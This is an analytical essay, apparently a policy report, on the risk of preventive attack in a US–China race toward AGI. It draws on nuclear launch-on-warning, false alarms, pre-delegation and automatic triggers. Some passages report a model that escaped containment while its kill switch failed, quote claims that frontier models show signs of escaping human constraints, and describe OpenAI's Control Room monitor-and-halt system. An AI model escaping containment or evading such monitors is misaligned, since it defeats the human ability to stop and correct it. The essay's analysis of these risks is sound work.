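How much talking could help depends on what each state would do if it trusted the other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a series of games. The first is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it. Both therefore choose sabotage, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth.

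Root then adds the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Repetition often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating in the next round. Fearon's gunslinger example suggests it might not help here, because a state that loses to a rival with a decisive advantage may not get another round.

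Katzke and Futerman think the states face a *trust dilemma* instead. Each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too, and races only because it can't be sure. They argue that superintelligence could be dangerous to the state that builds it. Its makers could lose control of it, and even if they kept control, it could give a few people so much power that democracy would not survive. A state that believed this would not want to race if its rival held back.

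In a trust dilemma, a reliable way to verify restraint could be enough to make both states hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that knew its rival was holding back would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties. Root's last model is closer to Katzke and Futerman's because it adds the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, which could give both states a reason to cooperate.

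Neither analysis can establish which game the United States and China are playing. That depends on how much their leaders value winning, safety and growth, which the modeller has to assume.

### Would leaders think this way?

Detailed studies of preventive war over AI find it less likely than the models might suggest. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

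Under the threshold model, the leader might be the more dangerous side because it would already know from experience what AGI could do, and so would have fewer doubts about how much it would lose if a rival caught up. Its AI might also make an attack more likely to work and retaliation easier to survive. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent over a technology it has not yet seen working. But a monopoly does not make a state attack. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

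Burdette and Demelash's low estimate depends on what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes a later version of their work, published by RAND, as finding that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These are close to the assumptions behind a short warning time. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, while saying little would leave them unprepared.

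Practical obstacles also count against an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war. In the model, the difficulty of hitting the targets raises C and lowers s, perhaps so far that no evidence would be enough to justify an attack. Unreliable intelligence keeps p low, but that prevents an attack only if leaders demand strong evidence, and leaders who think time is short may not.

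Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief among policymakers, which would delay a response but also remove the reason for a war. The same disbelief would make leaders underestimate the danger of losing control of their own AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

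Disbelief in a fast takeoff may therefore delay the danger of an attack more than it reduces it. Leaders who changed their minds only when the takeoff was obvious would go from seeing no reason to act to believing they had to act at once, with little time left to negotiate.

Official disbelief seems to be weakening in China. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance by Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that AI in military command leaves less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

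The essay may be only weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing AI development. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence. And jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence.

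Qing Yuan presents the explosion as a danger to everyone that no country can handle alone, and doesn't mention a rival using it to dominate China. If Chinese leaders share that view, bombing American data centres while continuing to build the same technology at home would leave much of the danger in place. They would have more reason to seek limits on both countries, as in Root's last model. Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, though China's short account of their meeting gave little more detail.

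A leader who takes an intelligence explosion seriously could also draw the opposite conclusion. If an American intelligence explosion might threaten China's survival whether or not the Americans kept control of it, the loss from failing to stop it would be larger, and China would need less evidence to justify an attack. Beijing's conclusion would depend partly on whether it thought there was still time to negotiate.

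## Nuclear launch on warning as a comparison

Governments have had to plan for a far shorter warning time since the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union built missiles that could reach the United States in half an hour. Many American missiles stand in silos at known locations, so an attack could destroy them before they left the ground. *Launch on warning* means firing such missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. "Launch under attack" usually means the same thing.

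### Thirty minutes, and how little of it is left for a decision

American satellites detect the infrared glow of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in flight. They detect it later than the satellites do because the curve of the Earth hides it at first.

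The military waits for radar data because it can expose false alarms from the satellites. Sunlight or a fire on the ground can look like a launch to an infrared sensor, but radar will not detect a missile there. Radars produce false alarms for different reasons. In 1960, one in Greenland triggered a missile attack warning after picking up echoes from the Moon.

Officers then have to agree on what the sensors show. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference call. At the first level, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. Senior officers join at the second level if the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, sees a possible threat. The president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, joins only at the third level.

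The president chooses from prepared plans and confirms the order with a personal code. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites an estimate by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that land-based missiles would fire in two minutes and submarine-launched missiles in 15. Blair also said nobody could reverse the order.

Published figures give a rough timetable for an attack by land-based missiles from Russia:

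| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 1–5 | Satellites detect the launch |
| 10–15 | Radars confirm that warheads are on the way |
| 15–18 | Officers assess the threat and reach the president |
| 18–23 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 23 | Last chance to order a launch that gets American missiles clear |
| 30 | Warheads land |

The 23rd minute comes from a 1975 RAND report, which found that American missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The three minutes for assessment are a guess. The president then has about five minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and Lewis allows two or three at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* Officers could give the president more time by calling as soon as satellites detected a launch, but the president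 would then be deciding before radars confirmed it.

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes or less. Subtracting the same seven minutes from a 15-minute flight leaves a total of eight minutes for detection, confirmation, assessment and decision, or three minutes if the flight takes ten.

On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile from an offshore submarine. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at 4 a.m. Odom later wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

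### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning but says it does not rely on that option. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, found that several administrations had held this policy. The study recommended keeping the option because an enemy that might hit only empty silos has less reason to attack. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning likewise aimed to leave Soviet planners uncertain how the United States would respond.

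Odom had wanted to cancel the option in 1979. He argued that the sensors were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick reply would hit empty Soviet silos. According to the National Security Archive (2019), George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, also criticised the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it. The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy again, and Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use.

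Russia appears to depend more on launching quickly. In October 2018, President Putin described a policy of striking back once Russia's warning system had confirmed an attack. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

China long kept a small arsenal, stored most warheads apart from their missiles, and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, but that seems to be changing. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), China is shifting towards launch on warning, or "early-warning counterstrike", and has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's new sensors and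 chain of command are better evidence of this shift than its warhead count.

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) doubts that the larger arsenal means a new strategy. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that, since the 1960s, the size of the force has followed the leaders' view of their main adversary, which is now the United States. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a launch on warning would keep that promise only if the warning was correct.

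### Four false alarms

Most alarms never get far. Hart and Goldwater counted the conference calls from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Duty officers, routine | 3,703 |
| Duty officers, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Senior officers | 4 |
| President | 0 |

One of the four senior conferences followed a real launch. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the predicted path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew where the missiles would land.

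The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more frightening. NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow passed from a computer test into the live display. The simulation was designed to look convincing, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that a local fault seemed unlikely because the warning appeared at several command centres. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

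Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly. Neither showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The check took about six minutes by most accounts.

Brzezinski later told a colleague, Robert Gates, that he had been a minute away from calling President Carter when an aide phoned to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this story to the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to the following June.

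The second case began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. The false warnings came from a 46-cent chip that was randomly replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's outgoing messages.

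Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and the screens showed conflicting data. The same fault set off another alert three days later. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews.

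On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, could not yet check with radar because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. By his own account, he reported after about five minutes that the alarm was false. He thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He had to wait about another 15 minutes to be sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

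On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway, carrying instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew. On radar, the rocket could have been an American missile from a submarine, perhaps sent to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The military alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who later said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators kept tracking the rocket, and after about eight minutes they could tell it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching.

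These checks were quick, but a president facing a missile from a nearby submarine might not have had five to eight minutes to spare. Chambers and colleagues find it reassuring that officers identified every false American warning before a president had to decide. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, the same alarms might have led officers to launch bombers or do something worse.

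### What a second check is worth

Suppose a government faces 1,000 situations in which a rival might be attacking, and the rival really is attacking in 20 of them, or 2%. A warning system is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. It raises the alarm in 18 of the 20 real attacks and in 98 of the other 980 situations. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

The government now checks those 116 cases with a second system that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms about 16 of the 18 real attacks but only about 10 of the 98 false alarms:

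| | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one positive | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| After two positives | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| After three positives | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% |

A government that launched on the first alarm would be wrong 84% of the time. If it waited for the second alarm, it would be wrong 38% of the time, but it would miss almost two of the real attacks that the first system had caught. Adding checks increases the risk of missing a real attack even when there is plenty of time.

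The second check also has to be independent. In November 1979, several command centres saw the same false attack because they were all displaying data from NORAD, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real. Partial dependence also weakens the check. If the second system repeats the first system's answer half the time, two positives raise the probability to only 24%, compared with 62% if the systems are independent.

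The probability of an attack before any warning matters just as much. In peacetime it might be one in 10,000, and two independent positives would then raise it only to 0.8%. American officers therefore consider the international situation when they assess an alarm. In a crisis, the same two positives could convince them that an attack is under way.

For AI, the starting probability could be much higher, because the leading companies are known to be trying to automate their research. Suppose a government already thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has started an intelligence explosion. Its spies then report one, and they are right 70% of the time, whether or not an explosion has started. The probability rises to 50%. In the earlier example of a state that would have only an even chance of acting in time if it waited for certainty, attacking became the better choice at 46%. So a single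 weak report could lead an already suspicious government to start a war.

Independent evidence would also be harder to find. Satellites and radars measure different physical effects, but a spy, a leaked document and a public benchmark may all reflect what the same few engineers believe. Analysts can also misread every source in the same way if they start from one mistaken assumption, as the Americans did with their photographs of China's nuclear plants.

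### How far the comparison holds for AI

Chambers and colleagues describe a constrained time window as one in which a country may see a chance to act before its position worsens or an option disappears. This also describes a state watching a rival's AI progress approach the last point at which the state can still respond. Its leaders, like those facing a nuclear warning, have to interpret ambiguous signals and fear that they will lose the ability to respond if they wait. Both groups can act on a false alarm or do too little about a real threat. They differ mostly in the responses available to them.

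| | Missile attack | Rival's intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes | Usually weeks or months |
| Start | A launch that sensors can detect | No single event |
| Purpose of acting | Retaliation | Prevention |
| Mild first steps | Getting bombers and command aircraft ready | Spying, negotiation, covert sabotage |
| End of a false alarm | No warheads land | Possibly never |
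| Experience with alarms | Thousands | None |

Over a longer timescale, checking a warning takes up a much smaller share of the available time. Radar confirmation can take a third or more of a missile's flight time. In the time budget's middle case, a state has 29 weeks of usable warning time, so spending two weeks finding a second source would use 7% of it. In the fast case, the same two weeks would use all of it. The nuclear comparison therefore applies best to the fastest takeoffs, though even then the government would have time to sleep, consult experts and call its rival.

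AI is harder to judge because there is no launch event. Operators of a missile warning system have to judge whether missiles have been launched, and within half an hour everyone knows whether they were right. A government might suspect a rival of having an intelligence explosion for a year without learning whether it was mistaken. Even if it sabotaged the rival's laboratory and progress slowed, it might not know whether an explosion had been under way.

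Warning crews also get a great deal of practice. They held well over 3,000 routine conferences in 18 months, mostly about real things their sensors had detected. The conferences taught them what harmless signals look like, and the false alarms exposed faults they could fix. No intelligence service has ever assessed a confirmed intelligence explosion, so none has a record for estimating how often its methods give false alarms.

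Petrov's reasoning would also be hard to apply. He had a clear idea of what an American attack should look like, and five missiles did not fit it. A foreign analyst has no comparable picture of an intelligence explosion, because forecasters disagree about whether it would begin with a sudden jump or a gradual acceleration.

One of the more encouraging differences is that a government that suspects an intelligence explosion can ask for an explanation, demand an inspection or step up its spying before it considers force. A president has few comparable choices once a nuclear missile is in the air. But even mild steps can frighten the other side. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond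 in kind, an official could not promise that they would not. A state that caught a rival breaking into its AI laboratories might likewise wonder whether an attack was coming.

The purpose of acting matters most when a state is deciding how long to wait. Launching on warning would only ensure that the United States used its silo-based missiles before they were destroyed. It would not save American cities from missiles already on their way. An attack on an AI programme is meant to prevent the harm entirely, so a state that waits too long could lose everything it was trying to protect. Many of the best arguments against launching on warning are therefore weaker against acting early on AI.

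### What submarines do for a president, and what might do it for AI

A president can wait for certainty if enough weapons will survive the attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning under Kennedy, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Submarines provide the same assurance more cheaply. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to American submarines on patrol, and noted that a submarine in danger can take steps to protect itself. A president who doubted a warning could let the half hour pass, lose some silos if the warning was right, and still retaliate the next day.

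In the earlier model of an attack decision, submarines keep the chance of being able to act later close to 100%, so the president should be almost certain that an attack is real before launching, however alarming the warning looks. This holds only if orders can still reach the submarines, so a president who feared losing contact with them might feel pressure to launch early anyway.

Submarines remove the need to launch nuclear weapons on warning by protecting them, since enemy cities and bases will still be there after the first strike. A state that fears a rival's AI programme has no close equivalent, because the target can move out of reach even if the state's own bombers and hackers may be safe.

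The submarines may be the closest thing to a remedy, because a state whose deterrent would survive its rival's superintelligence can investigate an early report before acting on it. But the rival also has to believe that the state would use its weapons. A government would very likely retaliate if nuclear weapons destroyed its capital. It is much less clear that it would start a nuclear war over repeated cyberattacks on its power grid or the slow loss of its industries and allies, since its own cities would be destroyed in return. Leaders who expected to be dominated this way could fully trust their submarines and still feel that they had to attack the data centres early.

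## Deciding in advance: pre-delegation and automatic triggers

A government that expects little warning can make part of its decision before the evidence arrives. In the time budget's middle case, the response takes 16 weeks. Suppose checking the evidence takes five of them, deciding takes eight and carrying out the attack takes three. If ministers had already agreed what to do once analysts confirmed the report, they would save the eight weeks, and the margin would grow from 13 weeks to 21. In the fast case, where each step takes half as long, the same agreement would save four weeks, but the attack would still come two weeks too late. To act in time, the government would also have to check the evidence less thoroughly.

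Deciding early can also make a threat more believable. A leader might see no sense in attacking a nuclear-armed rival, even after the rival has started an intelligence explosion. The rival may count on that restraint and go ahead. It could not count on it if the attack would happen regardless of what the leader thought at the time.

The drawback of deciding early is having to guess the circumstances. Ministers might agree in spring to sabotage a rival's laboratory as soon as AI ran its research. By autumn, the rival might have offered inspections, or copied its model weights to sites nobody could find, and the attack would make much less sense.

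### Four ways to decide early

Governments can commit themselves to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Who makes the final choice | What it saves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared red line | The leader, after the rival crosses the line | Debate about whether the act matters | Kennedy's warning about missiles in Cuba |
| Conditional plan | The leader, who approves or rejects it | Planning and preparation | The air strike plans for Cuba |
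| Pre-delegation | A subordinate, under stated conditions | Reaching the leader and waiting for an answer | Eisenhower's nuclear instructions |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody | Nearly everything after detection | A landmine |

A red line is the least legally binding form of advance commitment, but it can still be hard for a leader to abandon. In September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not cross it. Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send the missiles, and they were already on their way. The warning came too late to deter him, but it made the missiles harder for Kennedy to accept once they arrived. A state that draws a red line at automated AI research could make the same mistake if its rival has already begun it in secret.

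### Eisenhower's instructions

In the 1950s, a Soviet attack on Washington could have killed everyone entitled to order a nuclear response. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with *pre-delegation*, giving subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces how the policy developed. In March 1956, Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy. Late that year, he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command.

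Commanders' freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on the target, according to records the National Security Archive later obtained. They could fire on incoming bombers, or on submarines about to launch missiles at the United States, without asking anyone. Eisenhower thought that using nuclear weapons high in the air or at sea, far from civilians, was "a very much less serious matter". If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president first. If that failed, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

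Several conditions guarded against mistakes. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required each commander to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Before retaliating, he had to confirm that a nuclear attack had occurred, using procedures the president had approved. His authority ended as soon as he could reach the president again. A February 1957 draft on the website The President and the Bomb limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use at once. A parallel memorandum from the Office of the Historian required the Atlantic commander to tell his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Eisenhower did not want the authority to pass further down, for example to the head of an army in Europe, without his approval.

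His successors had doubts but kept the arrangement. In January 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the instructions stand, so they applied throughout the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963, McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. But fourteen months later he recommended an updated version, which President Johnson approved. Bruce Blair's research suggests that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s.

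The public knew none of this. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, spoke about commanders' authority over nuclear weapons, Johnson denied that they had any. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The secrecy avoided an argument with voters and allies, but it also left Soviet leaders with no official reason to believe that the United States would retaliate if they killed its president.

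### Perimeter

By the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. They considered a fully automatic retaliation system but rejected it. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, left the launch decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. By most accounts, they could act only if three things had happened: the leadership had switched the system on during a crisis, the officers had lost contact with their superiors, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The officers would then launch rockets to fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

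Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But Soviet leaders, who had as much reason as anyone to fear a surprise attack, chose to keep officers in the system. Accounts differ on whether those officers could have refused to launch or were only supposed to work through a checklist.

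Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. American presidents pre-delegated nuclear use partly for the same reason. In both countries, deciding in advance could give a leader more time, much as submarines do.

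That benefit depends on the response being retaliation. Perimeter's officers could wait for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but a state attacking an AI programme would have to act on less clear evidence. The nuclear precedents therefore support advance orders to protect or use a state's own deterrent much better than they support advance orders to attack a laboratory.

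### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a trigger for sanctions, known as *snapback*. Normally, Russia or China could have protected Iran after a breach by vetoing new sanctions in the United Nations Security Council. To prevent this, the negotiators agreed that the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

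Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020, but did not start snapback until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. The three governments decided Iran had not done enough, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

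The mechanism took 30 days, but the governments had taken more than five years to decide to use it. A fast trigger does not help much if the people who control it hesitate. The governments finally decided because the option was about to expire.

Snapback also left room for dispute about who could use it. In August 2020, the United States tried to restore the sanctions, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. In 2025, Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as invalid. Such a dispute weakens the enforcement of sanctions, but if a state bombed a rival's data centre under a similar clause, the damage would be done before anyone settled whether the clause applied.

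### MAIM's red line

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose an automatic trigger for MAIM. They want rivals to agree beforehand on what each step of escalation means, from spying to physical strikes. Otherwise, a state that discovered its data centre had been hacked might mistake the hack for the start of a war. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

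Hendrycks and Khoja draw the main red line at fully automated AI research. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is developing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

Critics object that there is no clear line for a rival to cross. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that superintelligence is much murkier than a nuclear bomb in its definition, threshold and implications. Leaders might be tempted to pretend nothing was happening. Their rivals might also not believe the threat, just as North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. A company could even get around the word "fully" by employing one person to approve every training run and saying that people were still in charge.

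Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" is too vague to be useful, but expect continuing talks between states to make a rough line clearer.

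The examples give only modest support. Rivals may have left the power grid alone because they had no reason to risk any war. Courts also settle disagreements about what was "reasonable", but the United States and China would each decide for themselves whether a laboratory had crossed the threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early and mild escalation can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with one advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues claim for covert sabotage, which is that unpredictable training runs can hide it. A developer that blames a failed run on a software bug has received no warning. To warn the developer, the attacker has to reveal that the failure was deliberate, even if it hides its own identity, and the developer will then start looking for the intruder.

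Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A rival that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. The reply is that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods, such as automated research. A rival that avoids those methods can keep the rest of its AI programme, so it has something to lose by using them. This works only if the rival believes that the attacker won't extend the threat to the rest of the programme.

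### What a trigger could measure

An *automatic trigger* sets off a response when a stated condition is met, with little or no further human choice. It would need something measurable, and every likely measure has weaknesses:

| Measure | How a rival could avoid setting it off | What could set it off by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or electricity at known sites | Improve software or use hidden sites | A popular new product |
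| Test scores of released models | Keep the best models private | A new training method |
| A company's own statements | Stop making them | A cautious company that warns early |
| Research done without people | Keep people to approve the AI's choices | One automated project mistaken for the whole laboratory |

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its own acceleration threshold. This is a real example of such an early warning, since people were still directing the company's research. If a foreign government had made that declaration the trigger for an attack, it would have attacked too early, and Anthropic and its competitors would have learned never to publish such a warning again.

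Someone could also set off a trigger on purpose. A third state that wanted the United States and China to fight could plant false laboratory records for one of them to find. A human analyst might ask why such valuable records had been so easy to steal, but a simple rule would count them as evidence.

Even a rare error becomes likely if a trigger stays active for long. Suppose a trigger has a 2% chance of a false alarm each month. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%. If both sides had triggers, one false alarm could lead to two attacks, because the first attack would correctly set off the other side's trigger.

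### Why secrecy defeats the purpose

A threat can deter only those who know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a nuclear war because the Soviets have not yet announced it. The Soviet Union made a milder version of this mistake with Perimeter, which the Western public first heard about in 1993, after the country had dissolved. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders that waiting was safe, but it could not deter an American president who had never heard of it.

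The earlier model of an attack decision gives a numerical example of this. As before, the state loses 20 if the rival succeeds and 3 if the state attacks, but now an attack has only a 10% chance of working. Attacking would prevent an expected loss of 2, which is less than 3, so a leader who was free to choose would not order it. If the rival knows this and has an 80% chance of starting an intelligence explosion, the state's expected loss is 16.

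Now suppose the state installs a trigger that attacks regardless. In an explosion it would lose 21, which is 3 for the attack plus 90% of 20. False alarms add about 1.1, or 38% of 3.

| | Chance that the rival starts an explosion | State's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 80% | 16.0 |
| Secret trigger | 80% | 17.9 |
| Public trigger that the rival mostly ignores | 75% | 16.9 |
| Public trigger that halves the risk | 40% | 9.5 |

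A secret trigger is the worst choice, because the state bears the consequences of its attacks without deterring anyone. A public trigger helps only if it reduces the chance of an intelligence explosion to about 70% or less, and if Rehman and colleagues are right, it might not reduce it that far.

A state could announce which activity it would not tolerate while keeping its detection methods secret. The rival would know what to avoid but would find it harder to continue the activity undetected.

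### Halting an AI in 35 seconds

Stopping an AI can be very quick if its owner cooperates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and, by the company's own account, halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of a model in training and, depending on the risk, can alert staff or pause the job. When a stopped job next requests output from a model, the software checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay further.

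An incident in September shows why a company might want such a system. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A government that relied on an automatic trigger could also discover during an emergency that the trigger did not work.

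If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, OpenAI's software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. This is sensible because a company loses some research time in an unnecessary halt but can restart the job afterwards. A system that launches attacks would need the opposite design, in which a fault prevents an attack.

No foreign government can shut down a job at OpenAI itself. It would have to persuade the United States to share control, perhaps through the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, and both sides would have to trust that the switch covered every important data centre. Without cooperation, a rival that wanted to stop the job would have to attack, which would take weeks or months to prepare and risk war.

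### Current rules on human control

Governments have made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but not about attacks on AI. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan (2024) report in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision, which would include interpreting a warning.

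In May 2026, the Trump administration reaffirmed that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists similar commitments by Russia, India and Pakistan. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select and authorise a weapon's targets. A weapon with a person "on the loop" can act without approval, but the person can interrupt it.

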